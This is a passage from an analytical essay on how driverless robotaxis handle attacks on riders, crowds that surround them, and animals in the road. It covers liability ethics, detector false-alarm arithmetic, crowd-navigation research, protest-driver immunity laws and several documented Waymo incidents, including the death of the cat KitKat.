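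Mieses's family said that he had got off his bike to help. If so, the person most harmed by Lien's escape was not one of the attackers. The escape also failed to end the attack, because Lien got caught in traffic. A robotaxi would have a better view than he had of who was standing where, but it could get caught at the next red light. Prosecutors may be more forgiving towards a frightened father than towards a company that had planned for the situation.

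### Whether attackers forfeit protection

The moral case for driving off does not depend on what prosecutors would do. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* starts from the view that people have a right not to be harmed but can lose some of it through their own actions. Killing three robbers who are trying to kill someone for her wallet is permissible if nothing else will save her, even though three deaths are worse than one. Kauppinen calls the robbers "liable" to harm, meaning that harming them would not wrong them, whether or not they deserve it.

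Kauppinen extends the idea to accidents. Three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck, and the driver can avoid them only by steering towards a man on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks she should not, because the students, unlike the man, created the danger. But if three marathon runners end up in the road because of misleading signs, he thinks they keep their full rights and the driver should save the larger number.

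Kauppinen proposes three conditions for responsibility: the person could have known that their action risked creating a dangerous situation, could have done something else without unreasonable sacrifice, and acted voluntarily. If harm is then unavoidable, it should fall on the responsible person where possible. A man who stops a robotaxi to attack its riders would normally meet all three conditions, so Kauppinen's argument implies that he should be hurt rather than a rider if one of them has to be.

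One objection is that an attacker may lose only part of his protection against harm. Spitting on the window, for example, does not make it acceptable for the car to crush his legs. Kauppinen's account allows for this, since liability comes in degrees, but the software then has to assess how serious the attack is as well as who is responsible. An attacker having a psychotic episode may also not meet the condition of acting voluntarily. Fulop thought that his attacker was neither on drugs nor otherwise impaired, but he had several minutes to judge this.

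Forfeiture also does not justify harming bystanders. The people who cheered on Fulop's attacker behaved badly, but cheering is not an assault, and others in the street may only have been walking past. Kauppinen argues that people who use self-driving cars accept a small share of responsibility for the risk. If a car is out of control and must either hit a sunbather or crash with its user inside, he thinks more of the risk should fall on the user, perhaps through a lottery that endangers the user four times in five and the sunbather once in five. This argument is weaker when an attacker has created the danger, but riders still have little justification for asking the car to push through a crowd.

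Kauppinen himself raises the objection that matters most for engineers. To assign risk by responsibility, the car would have to determine whether someone acted recklessly, intentionally or by innocent mistake. He thinks people are fairly good at judging this, but that it is "quite impossible" for present and near-future cars to do it in real time. He was writing around 2020, and AI models have since become much better at interpreting video. A six-minute attack also gives them far more video to interpret than a crash does. But even a very good detector would sometimes mistake an innocent person for an attacker, and attacks are so rare that these mistakes would outnumber the correct alarms.

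### One real alarm in a hundred

Suppose one stop in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector raises the alarm in 99% of attacks and 0.1% of ordinary stops. In ten million stops, it would detect 99 of the 100 attacks but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of stops that are attacks, s the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f the share of ordinary stops that set it off. Catching every attack instead of 99% would barely change the result. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would make about half of all alarms real, but the detector would then have to be right about 99,999 out of every 100,000 ordinary stops.

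The assumed rate of attacks is probably too high. If a ride includes ten stops, California's 1.5 million Waymo rides in September 2026 included about 15 million stops, and one attack per 100,000 stops would mean 150 attacks that month. The few filmed incidents from 2024 suggest closer to ten a month, although many attacks may go unfilmed. With ten attacks a month, the detector would give about 500 false alarms a day in California, and only about one alarm in 1,500 would be real.

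Riders can improve these odds by confirming alarms. Suppose that, after an alarm, riders call for help in 90% of real attacks and in one false alarm out of 1,000. Ten million stops would then produce 89 real confirmed alarms and ten false ones, so about 90% of the confirmed alarms would be real. However, a scene that triggers a false alarm may frighten the rider too. If riders call for help in one false alarm out of 50, they confirm 200 false alarms, and the share of real ones falls to about 31%.

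In both the Fulop and Watson cases, the riders told Waymo about the attack while it was happening. Better detection might have brought help a little sooner, but the car would have stayed where it was because of the company's rule about moving near people.

### What a false alarm would cost

Most alarms that no rider has confirmed are false, so it makes sense to rank the car's possible responses by how much each would harm innocent people.

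| Response | Harm if the alarm is false | Effect in a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors | Shuts out a friend, or a rider who has stepped out | Keeps attackers out while the glass holds |
| Call staff or police | Wastes their time | Brings advice at once and police some minutes later |
| Sound the horn | Startles people and annoys neighbours | May attract witnesses or enrage the attacker |
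| Reverse, or drive off along a clear path | Abandons someone at the kerb, with some risk of catching a hand or foot | Gets the rider away unless the attackers follow |
| Push forward against a person | May injure or kill someone who did nothing | May free the rider, probably by hurting someone |

The reasoning is the same as for braking when the object ahead may be a person. If only one alarm in 100 is real, a response is worthwhile only if its benefit in a real attack is at least 99 times its harm in a false alarm. Locking the doors easily meets that standard, although it can shut passengers out. Gazetteer SF describes a video of men jumping on a stopped Waymo, in which the women inside got out and then found they were locked out.

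An automatic call to Waymo's staff would also be worthwhile. They would have to filter the calls before passing any to 911, because 500 a day would seriously burden the police. Sounding the horn once is harmless, but residents of Santa Monica have already objected to Waymo's cars beeping. It would be better to leave the horn to the rider, who knows whether anything is wrong.

Pushing forward is far worse. Suppose one push in 20 seriously injures the person in front. If the car pushed forward after every alarm from ten million stops, it would seriously injure about 500 innocent people to respond to 99 attacks. If it waited for a rider to confirm each alarm and riders made few mistakes, it would push forward after ten false alarms and 89 real ones, seriously injuring an average of 0.5 innocent people and about 4.5 attackers.

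The benefit depends on how many riders would otherwise get hurt. No rider in the better-documented attacks above suffered a serious physical injury. If one attack in 100 would cause such an injury, pushing forward in 89 attacks would prevent about 0.9 injuries to riders. That is more than the half injury it would cause to innocent people but far less than the five injuries it would cause in total. Pushing forward would therefore reduce harm only if an attacker's injury counted for less than about a tenth of anyone else's. Only someone who thinks attackers forfeit nearly all their protection could accept that. These figures are invented, and they leave out injuries to bystanders, which would make pushing forward look worse.

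### Staying put

Waymo's public defence of its policy is brief. It told Fulop that the doors would protect him, and a spokesperson later called the attack a "rare occurrence" and said that support staff had stayed on the phone throughout. Another spokesman called harassment of riders and attempts to enter a car during a ride "extremely rare", according to Anchorage Daily News' *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024).

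The company could argue more convincingly that a car that will not move near people cannot hurt someone by mistaking them for an attacker, and that most attacks so far have ended when the attackers lost interest. A mistake could also put a company out of business. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later closed the service.

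Fulop replied that riders "deserve more safety than that if someone is trying to attack us". He stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the policy changed. Riders can also point out that they got away unharmed partly by luck, because six minutes is a long time to rely on a window for protection, and in Watson's case the glass broke.

Koopman told Gazetteer SF that human drivers "are the captain of the ship", responsible for whatever happens to the vehicle as well as for steering it. A company that removes the driver takes over that responsibility. California law already places a similar duty on bus companies. In *Lopez v. Southern California Rapid Transit District* (1985), the state's Supreme Court held that a bus operator must protect passengers from assaults by other passengers. The court said a driver could, for example, warn the troublemakers or call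 the police, so the duty does not necessarily require force. It may or may not extend to an attack from outside a robotaxi.

A car could sometimes get a rider away from an attacker without running anyone over. Waymo told Fulop that it would not move the car while someone was "standing nearby", which rules out leaving even when the attacker is beside the car and the road ahead is clear. A human driver would probably drive away in that situation. Doing so could still injure the attacker, who may be holding a door handle or have a foot next to a wheel, but the car could start at a crawl and stop if he moved in front or got caught. The sensors measure his distance from the car well, so Waymo could keep a wide margin for ordinary stops and allow a smaller one once a rider has reported an attack and staff have checked the cameras.

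## Crowds that surround a car

A crowd may block every side of a robotaxi, whereas a lone attacker usually leaves at least one side clear. Most people in the crowd have probably done nothing wrong. The right response depends on why they are there, which the car's sensors cannot detect.

Cameras and lidar give the planner each person's position and speed. Two hundred people could produce similar readings whether they are leaving a concert, dancing at a festival, marching with banners or attacking the car. In each case, they could be on every side, some within arm's length. But these crowds will behave differently over the next few minutes, so the car should respond differently to each.

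| Crowd | What the people will probably do | What suits a car among them |
|---|---|---|
| People leaving a show | Thin out fairly soon, and step aside for a slow car | Wait, or creep forward as gaps open |
| A street celebration | Stay for hours and drift back into any gap | Leave early, by the way it came |
| A protest | Move along a route, or hold the road on purpose | Stop well short and take another street |
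| A mob | Stay close until the police arrive or they lose interest | Get any riders away, if there is a route that hits nobody |

Some clues are easy to use. People leaving a show mostly walk the same way, which software can detect from their positions alone, and an operator can look up festivals and permitted marches in advance. But a celebration can turn violent within minutes, and one crowd can contain several kinds of people, so a single label for the whole crowd can be wrong for some of them. When a Waymo burned in San Francisco's Chinatown in 2024, the street was full of people celebrating the Lunar New Year. *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024) quotes a local reporter who said firefighters had heard that around ten people were involved.

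### The freezing robot problem

A planner may find no way through a crowd even if everyone in it is harmless. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the "freezing robot" problem. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

The planner first predicts each person's path separately. Because a person might turn or speed up, it marks out a region where that person could be, and the region grows the further ahead it predicts. It then rejects every path for the car that crosses one of these regions.

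In his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) explains the growth in uncertainty with a Kalman filter, a standard prediction method. At each step into the future, the uncertainty changes from P to APAᵀ + Q, where A projects the person's position and speed forward and Q is the uncertainty added by unpredictable movements. A new measurement would reduce P, but none is available for future steps.

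Suppose two people stand six metres apart and a car two metres wide needs to pass between them. The planner avoids everywhere each person might plausibly be, an area whose radius grows by one metre for every second it looks ahead. After t seconds, the clear gap is 6 − 2t metres. It is as wide as the car after two seconds and gone after three. If the car needs three seconds to get there, the planner rejects the route, even if neither person moves. In a dense crowd, the planner rejects routes in every direction for the same reason.

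To stop robots freezing, some researchers built more accurate models of how individuals walk. Others held the uncertainty in the predictions at a small fixed value, because the planner would soon take new measurements and predict again. Trautman found that this could work in a sparse crowd, but that a robot could still freeze in a dense one even with perfect predictions. If people are walking towards it shoulder to shoulder, there may be no gap wide enough, however accurate the predictions are. The robot then has to go round them or stop, even if they would have let it through. In one test, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

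The underlying mistake is to predict that people will walk as if the robot were not there. According to Trautman, any planner that assumes this will freeze in a dense enough crowd.

### Predicting that people will make room

People get through crowds because they adjust to one another. Trautman and Krause's solution was to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, give the probability of a whole set of paths as

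p(r, f₁, …, fₙ) = (1/Z) × ψ × p(r) × p(f₁) × … × p(fₙ)

where

- r is the robot's path and f₁ to fₙ are the paths of the n people;
- each p on the right is the probability of one path considered by itself, given the measurements so far;
- ψ (psi) lowers the probability of paths that come too close together;
- Z scales the result so that all the probabilities add up to one.

For every pair of paths at every moment, ψ contains a factor of 1 − α·exp(−d/2h²), where d is the distance between the paths at that moment. α (between 0 and 1) sets how much the factor shrinks when the paths are close, and h sets the safety margin. The factor is close to 1 when the paths are far apart. If α is 1, it falls to zero when they are in the same place.

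Suppose a person, considered alone, is four times as likely to walk straight on as to drift aside. If the robot moves forward, walking straight on would almost cause a collision, so its ψ is 0.1. Drifting aside has a ψ of 0.8. The relative scores are 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The model therefore predicts that the person is twice as likely to drift aside as to walk straight on, so the planner can consider a path it would otherwise reject. The robot takes the first step of the most probable set of paths, measures everyone's position again and repeats the calculation.

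Trautman and colleagues tested this in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology, where a robot crossed six metres through lunchtime crowds 488 times in about three months. At close to one person per square metre, the full method performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

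An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot in case of emergency, which probably influenced the crowd. The diners also had to notice the robot before they could make room for it. Its first version was so low that people in a crowd hardly saw it, so the researchers gave it a body the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

A car is easier to notice than a small robot but needs much more room. In a crowd of one person per square metre, two or three people must step aside for a robot half a metre wide to move forward five metres. For a car two metres wide, ten people must step aside. At four people per square metre, 40 must, and they may have no room to do so.

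The method also fails if people do not want to make room. The formula assumes that everyone avoids getting close to the car, but a protester sitting in front of it, or a man holding on to it, is close on purpose. The model gives a low probability to what that person is doing and keeps predicting that they will move. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people behave as predicted, and that this is presumably untrue.

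Engineers could add deliberate blockers to the model. Suppose the initial probability that the person in front is a blocker is 10%, and that blockers always stay put while anyone else has a 20% chance of staying for each further five seconds. If the person is still there after five seconds, the probability that they are a blocker is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36%. After 15 seconds it is 93%. That should stop the car from creeping towards someone who will not move, and the software could alert staff. The car would be stuck again, although stopping would be justified. The calculation also cannot distinguish someone who refuses to move from someone who can't.

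*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel et al., 2020) relies less on people giving way. The software predicts where a robot would freeze or get in people's way and steers it around that zone. In difficult tests, in simulation and with real robots indoors, this reduced freezing by more than 80%. A small robot can often go around a group of people in a hall, but a car has to turn onto another street before it reaches a crowd that fills the road.

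### Attacks by crowds

The Chinatown car was driving along Jackson Street at about 9 pm on 10 February 2024 when the crowd surrounded it, according to Waymo's statement in The Autopian's *A Mob Just Vandalized A Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2024). People broke its windows and threw a firework inside, which set it on fire. PopSci's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco* reports that the car was empty and no injuries were reported. Reuters' *Crowd sets Waymo self-driving vehicle ablaze in San Francisco* called it the most destructive attack on driverless vehicles in the country up to then. Mollman, who had several videos, could not say the next day whether the cause was a celebration that got out of hand or hostility to robotaxis, so software in the car would have had little chance of telling in time.

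In June 2025, people in Los Angeles damaged at least six Waymo cars during protests against federal immigration raids, and burned some of them completely. Mathews (2025), in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*, reports that the passengers had got out before the attacks and that no riders or employees were hurt. Analysts put the cost of each car at $150,000 to $200,000, but Waymo gave no figure for its losses. It was unclear whether protesters had targeted the cars or the cars had just happened to be nearby.

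A crowd in San Francisco's Marina District did less damage. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) describes a video from around the start of September 2025 in which men climbed on a Waymo and one jumped off it to cheers. At one point three Waymos had stalled. Police arrived just before 2 am and cleared a path for the blocked car, which was empty and had no visible damage. Selika Josiah Talbott, a former federal adviser on self-driving cars, pointed out that the climbers could have landed on their heads or ended up under the car.

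The evidence is much weaker for an attack in San Francisco around 21 January 2026. *California Mob Brutally Wrecks Waymo Self-Driving Car With Passenger Inside* (Natividad, 2026) relies on social media video and unnamed witnesses. The video shows people kicking and stamping on a Waymo near Harrison and Main streets. The witnesses said that a sideshow, an illegal gathering where drivers perform stunts, had trapped the car, and that the crowd attacked after the passenger complained. Natividad did not establish what happened to the reported passenger or whether the car was beyond repair. The video is good evidence that people attacked the car, but not that anyone was inside.

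In the three better-documented cases, the cars were empty when people attacked or climbed on them. As with the attempted thefts, an empty car can usually stay still, whatever kind of crowd it is in. If it burns, however, its lithium-ion batteries give off toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride, which is why police in Los Angeles told people to keep away.

### The Fourth of July

A crowd can also stop a fleet without attacking it. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes, despite advance planning and a geofence, a virtual boundary meant to manage traffic. Shuttle buses got stuck in the same congestion, and some vehicles reportedly ran out of battery power. Tow trucks could not get through either, so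 removing some vehicles took three or four hours.

Barmann adds that Waymo cars drove over lit fireworks and appeared to stall in large numbers on a major road through the Presidio, a park in the north of the city. Uber, a competitor, wrote to the city blaming Waymo for many of the obstructions. None of these accounts shows how much of the gridlock the robotaxis caused. The roads were already congested, which helped trap the cars, and the trapped cars made the congestion worse.

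On 16 July, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin. He said that by the end of the show, Waymo's cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" and brought traffic to a standstill. He warned that in a major emergency, the stalled cars could have blocked firefighters and ambulances too. He also cited a power cut in December 2025, when robotaxis blocked intersections. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that he asked for new statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

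Lurie wanted companies to keep disabled cars out of travel lanes, change routes and service in real time, share live data with the city and prove through testing that their cars can handle large public events. He summed this up as "prove it before you deploy it". Keeping disabled cars out of travel lanes would be a major change, because a stop in the car's own lane can currently count as a minimal risk condition. Testing for large events would be difficult, because a company can't easily stage a trial with 100,000 people. It could test in simulation, but the results would depend on assumptions about how people make room, and the same kind of assumptions fail in real crowds.

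Waymo replied that it had successfully served some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup matches, the Super Bowl and basketball's All-Star Weekend, and that it would keep working with city agencies. These events are evidence that its cars can cope with some crowds. But in its reply Waymo did not explain what went wrong on 4 July or accept any of Lurie's demands. By the end of the month, federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews had also been proposed, according to Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*.

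### Keeping cars away

The companies mainly respond to crowds by keeping their cars out of them, either by closing part of the service area or by suspending service. This avoids both the freezing problem and the need to judge what a crowd intends. After the fires in Los Angeles, Waymo removed its cars from downtown but kept operating elsewhere in the region.

A closure works only if the company knows about the crowd in time. Waymo stopped its downtown service on Monday, 9 June 2025, but a photograph published by Mathews shows a car burning there the day before. Fireworks and New Year celebrations are scheduled in advance, and a march may have a permit, but Waymo gets no notice that a sideshow will form or that people leaving bars at 2 am will climb on a car.

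If the first car to meet a crowd reports it, the company can reroute the others. Rerouting may have come too late in the Marina District, where three cars stalled, or all three may have been there before the crowd formed. It also doesn't help the first car, or cars that have to cross the crowd to leave the closed area.

Closures also withdraw transport just when many people want it. If 2% of the 100,000 spectators on 4 July had wanted a Waymo home and had travelled in pairs, they would have needed 1,000 cars. Waymo had about 1,200 in the whole city, by one later estimate. If the waterfront is closed, some of these people will walk to the edge of the closed area and order a car there. If all 1,000 pickups took place within an hour, a car would arrive about every four seconds, and the closure could cause a traffic jam at its edge. Spreading the pickups over many streets would help, as would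 holding back cars when those streets fill up, but people would then wait longer.

A company may also close an area when the public would prefer it to stay open. Suppose a closure cancels 2,000 rides at $20 each, which costs the company $40,000 in fares. If a car is worth $150,000 to $200,000, the closure pays for itself with a 20% to 27% chance of saving one. This calculation leaves out the passengers, some of whom may be trying to get away from the same crowd. But a passenger stuck in a car among attackers is worse off than one who has to walk, and the company cannot always tell in advance whether a closure will spare passengers an attack or just leave them to walk.

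### Laws that protect drivers who hit protesters

Some American states protect drivers who injure people in crowds. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *US Protest Law Tracker* lists such laws in Florida, Iowa and Oklahoma, all from 2021, and in Louisiana, from 2024. It covers proposals in 20 states, not including California, and most of the proposals failed. The laws therefore would not have applied to the incidents above, but Waymo also operates in Florida.

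Supporters say the laws protect drivers from rioters who might attack them. ICNL replies that existing law already protects people who act in genuine self-defence, and that the new laws encourage drivers who look for conflict with protesters. It counts more than a hundred protesters hit by cars at Black Lives Matter protests in the summer of 2020. The supporters' argument is weaker for a robotaxi company because it depends on the driver being a frightened person.

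The wording also fits autonomous cars poorly. Oklahoma Statutes' *Liability of motor vehicle operator fleeing from a riot* (2023) gives civil and criminal immunity to an operator who unintentionally injures or kills someone while fleeing a riot with due care. But the operator must reasonably believe that fleeing is necessary to protect "the motor vehicle operator" from serious injury or death. Neither software nor a company in another state can suffer such an injury, and the text does not mention passengers. Louisiana's law similarly requires the driver to reasonably believe that he himself is in immediate danger.

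Iowa Code's *Immunity from civil liability for certain vehicle operators* (2025) protects "the driver of a vehicle who is exercising due care" from being sued by someone who was blocking traffic during a protest, riot or disorderly conduct, even if the driver was not in danger. The immunity does not cover reckless or wilful misconduct, or injuries to a protester who had a valid permit to be in that street. It is unclear whether a driverless car has a "driver" in this sense. Iowa Code's *Definitions* limits the term "conventional human driver" to a natural person, but another section of Iowa Code (2026) treats an automated system as performing the physical acts such a driver would have to perform. A company could argue that this makes the system the driver, and the injured person could reply that performing a driver's actions does not confer a driver's immunity.

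Even if a court accepted the company's argument, the immunity might not cover a decision to push through a crowd. Because the company would have planned for this, it would find it harder to argue that an injury was unintentional in Oklahoma, or not reckless in Iowa. These laws would better suit a car that crawled away along a clear path and ran over someone's foot.

Florida's wording is the most useful to a company because it does not mention drivers. Florida Statutes' *Affirmative Defense in Civil Action; Party Convicted of Riot* (2021) gives anyone facing a claim for damages a defence if the injured person was "acting in furtherance of a riot". The defendant must show that the injured person was convicted of riot, or prove that the person more likely than not committed that crime. A company would not need to rely on Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic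 and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024) to use this defence. That provision makes the automated system the car's legal operator, but only for the purposes of the traffic chapter.

No court appears to have considered the question. Smatko's *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida* (2026) found no reported Florida decision on any injury claim from a crash involving a fully autonomous vehicle. The riot defence does not prevent criminal charges. Dave Aronberg, a former Florida prosecutor, told PolitiFact that a driver who hits a non-violent protester holding a sign can face prosecution.

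In 2024 Florida's Supreme Court also narrowed the definition of rioting to cover only people who engage in violent disorder or intend to help others do so. If ten people in a crowd of 200 are attacking a car and it hits one of the 200 at random, the defence has a 95% chance of failing. The attackers are likely to be closest to the car, which improves the company's odds, but people trying to pull them away are likely to be just as close.

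## Animals on the road and under the car

A driverless car has to avoid hitting people in almost any circumstances, even people who block it on purpose. Animals are harder to write a rule for, because braking for one sometimes does more harm than hitting it. A collision with a moose can kill the people in the car, so the car should brake as hard as it can. Braking hard for a squirrel, which poses no such danger, could cause a crash with the vehicle behind. Dogs fall between the two, and the right response depends on the car's speed, the traffic behind it and the room on either side.

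### An animal ten metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) on a dry road and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is v²/(2a), or about 13 metres. The table adds the distance the car travels before the brakes take effect. It uses a delay of 0.2 seconds, which is plausible for software, and one of 1.5 seconds, which is commonly assumed for human drivers.

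| | 0.2-second delay | 1.5-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before braking | 3 m | 20 m |
| Braking distance | 13 m | 13 m |
| Total stopping distance | 16 m | 33 m |
| Speed on reaching an animal 10 m ahead | 20 mph | 30 mph |
| Highest speed from which the car could stop within 10 m | 23 mph | 12 mph |

If an animal appears 10 metres ahead, neither driver can stop in time. The software brakes for about the last 7.3 metres and hits the animal at √(v² − 2a × 7.3), or about 20 mph. The human driver hits it at 30 mph, before touching the brake. A small animal will often die either way. Fast reactions make the most difference when the animal is between 16 and 33 metres away, because only the software can stop in time at those distances.

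Steering doesn't help much. If the car can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared, it shifts only about 0.7 metres before it reaches the animal. That may be enough to miss a cat at the edge of the car's path, but not one in the middle, and the cat may run in the direction the car steers.

Now suppose another car is following 15 metres behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking just as hard. If the driverless car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it hits the animal at 20 mph, and the car behind hits the driverless car at about 19 mph. If it brakes at 5, it hits the animal at 23 mph, but the car behind just manages to stop. The gentler braking looks better for a dog, but the car should brake as hard as it can for a child, because hitting a child 3 mph slower matters more than avoiding a crash between two cars whose occupants have seat belts.

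Rear-end crashes are the most common type for driverless cars. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,437 crashes of automated light vehicles that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. About 31% were rear-end crashes, and in 97% of those another vehicle hit the automated one. Of the vehicles hit from behind with no safety driver on board, 78% had already stopped and 9% were slowing down. Sudden braking, for animals or anything else, therefore seems to cause a small share of these crashes.

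The car also has to predict where the animal will go. For *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems*, Tran, Parker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 papers, 39 YouTube videos and 11 Reddit discussions, and interviewed eight experts. One expert said that kangaroos move unpredictably in bursts, while cassowaries tend to follow set paths. Another pointed out that a dog on a leash behaves differently from a loose one. A single prediction model for all animals would therefore often be wrong.

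### Dogs that ran into the road

Around midday on 21 May 2023, a Waymo test car killed a small dog on Toland Street in San Francisco. Guzman (2023), in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*, reports that the car was travelling at roughly 23 mph when the unleashed dog ran out of a homeless encampment from behind a parked vehicle. The safety driver, who was at the wheel but not driving, reported being unable to see the dog. According to Waymo, the software identified the dog correctly but could not avoid it.

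Waymo reconstructed the crash in simulation and replaced its software with NIEON, a model of a human driver who always pays attention and never gets tired. Waymo concluded that the crash was unavoidable. This is believable because, at 23 mph, a car that starts braking after 0.2 seconds needs nearly 10 metres to stop, and a driver who starts braking after 1.5 seconds needs 23 metres. A dog that comes out from behind a parked vehicle may be much closer than either distance.

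But Waymo built both the model driver and the simulation. If the model driver started at 23 mph, the test also could not show whether a careful person would have slowed down earlier, after seeing an encampment where loose dogs might live. Braking can also make a crash less severe even when it can't prevent it. According to a Reddit discussion that Tran and colleagues reviewed, neither the car nor the safety driver braked. If that is right, the car did nothing to reduce the severity of the collision.

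On 30 November 2025, another Waymo hit a small, unleashed dog in San Francisco's Western Addition. Waymo's report to NHTSA (2025) gives the time as 8:17 pm and the car's speed as 20 mph, but does not mention the car slowing down. The dog's family later had it put down. One passenger wrote on Reddit that a human driver might have hit the dog too. According to Newswav's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco*, the passenger added that a person would have reacted differently to a bump followed by "a car full of screaming people".

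Other reports describe cars that did react. In June 2026 a dog came out from between two parked cars in San Francisco. Waymo told NHTSA (2026) that its car, travelling at 16 mph, slowed and steered left but still hit the dog. The dog's leash ended up under a front tyre. A trailing leash, like a ball rolling into the street, is a sign that a person may follow.

Tesla reported a similar daytime case to NHTSA, from Austin in September 2025. Its car, with a safety monitor on board, was approaching a green light at 27 mph when a dog ran into the junction. Tesla said the car slowed and moved left within its lane, but its bumper pushed the dog into the path of a van. The dog then got up and ran off. Moving left may have softened the impact, but it did not protect the dog from traffic on the other side.

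At higher speeds the car has even less chance of avoiding an animal. Waymo reported to NHTSA that one of its cars, travelling at 48 mph, hit a deer that ran into its lane in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, in May 2026. With a 0.2-second delay, a car needs about 37 metres to stop from that speed. Waymo also reported that four months earlier, in Del Valle, Texas, a raccoon ran in front of a car travelling at 49 mph, and the car slowed to yield. Braking hard for a raccoon on a fast road makes sense only if the lane behind is clear, whereas a deer is large enough to injure the people in the car.

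### The cat under the car

KitKat was a tabby cat who lived at Randa's Market in San Francisco's Mission District. At about 11:40 pm on 27 October 2025, a Waymo stopped outside the shop to pick up passengers. It ran over him as it left, and he died soon afterwards.

Three days later, Waymo said that a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". But two witnesses told Mission Local (2025) that KitKat had sat in front of the car for about seven seconds before he walked underneath.

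In December the shop's owner released security footage that supported the witnesses' accounts. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) describes how Meg Brigman, who had petted the cat earlier that evening, crouched by the car and tried to lure him out, but he retreated further under it. She stepped back, the car pulled away, and a rear tyre hit him. Mission Local reported that he was under the car for about 25 seconds.

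Waymo spokeswoman Katherine Barna said the car's own video matched this sequence, and that the company had left Brigman out of its statement to avoid suggesting she was to blame. That explains the omission, but not why Waymo said the cat had darted under a car that was already moving. In November, before the footage came out, Waymo had given NHTSA (2025) a much fuller account, in which the cat was sitting partly under the front right corner, the pedestrian reached for it, and the cat moved further under the car before the car set off.

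Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, told Mission Local that driverless cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. She said that a human driver would probably have seen the cat go under the car and realised it was still there, but that a driverless car has no memory and immediately loses track of the animal.

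Her criticism fits what happened, but it is too sweeping as a description of the technology. Tracking software normally keeps an object on its list for a while after the sensors lose it, or a car would lose track of every pedestrian who walked behind a van. The software predicts where the object has gone, with growing uncertainty, and deletes it if the sensors don't detect it again. This works for a pedestrian who soon reappears but works badly for a cat, which may sit under a car for as long as the car stays there. Waymo's report to NHTSA shows that its recordings captured the cat, but staff may have spotted it only when they watched the video afterwards. The software may never have detected the cat, may have deleted it from the list, or may have kept tracking it and still calculated that the way was clear.

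A better rule would be to treat an animal as still under the car until the sensors see it leave. The difficulty is that it may leave unseen. Let s be the chance that the cat is still there after a certain time, and m the chance that the sensors miss it when it leaves. If they have seen nothing, the probability that it is still there is

s / [s + (1 − s)m]

Suppose a cat under the car has a 50% chance of leaving in any ten seconds, and the sensors miss one departure in ten. If they haven't detected the cat leaving, the probability that it is still there is 59% after 30 seconds, 14% after a minute and about 0.2% after two minutes. Waiting is therefore a slow way to be sure the cat has gone. A short beep might scare it out, much as people in cold places bang on the bonnet before starting the engine. The car could also ask the passengers to look.

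Sensors under the car would show directly whether an animal is there. Barna confirmed that Waymo's cars have none, and said that the cars have no blind spots around them but, like other cars, cannot see the road below. Brigman and the shop's owner both suggested adding underbody sensors. The Changing Lanes newsletter article *The Death of KitKat* (2025) explains why this is hard. Low-mounted cameras collect dirt, snow and spray, and hit kerbs and debris. Lidar typically cannot make out objects closer than 30 to 50 centimetres.

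The article also considers having cars scan their surroundings fully, then crawl at 5 km/h for the first three metres. It warns that a 15-second scan at every pickup would block bike lanes and buses. But the crawl itself would add less than a second, since it takes about 2.5 seconds to cover three metres, compared with 1.7 if the car accelerates gently. A rear tyre has to travel about three metres to reach a cat beside the front one, so the crawl would give the cat a little more time to escape and anyone nearby a little more time to shout.

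Shouting would not have helped Brigman much, because the car had no driver to hear her. The official way to report a problem from outside a Waymo was to scan a QR code that led to a web page with contact details. She later wondered whether she should have stood in front of the car. It would probably have waited for her, as Waymos do even for people who mean harm, but her partner thought standing there would have been far too risky.

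Brigman believes that a human driver would have seen her kneeling and asked if everything was all right. This is a stronger argument than the one about object permanence, because a driver in the left-hand seat could easily have missed a cat by the right front wheel at night, but would have been less likely to miss a woman peering under the car. The law professor Matthew Wansley told The New York Times that Waymo's software predicts people's movements well and can interpret a police officer's hand signals, but probably could not work out that her crouching signalled a problem. The software correctly treated her as a pedestrian and waited until she had moved, but it did not infer from her behaviour that something was under the car.

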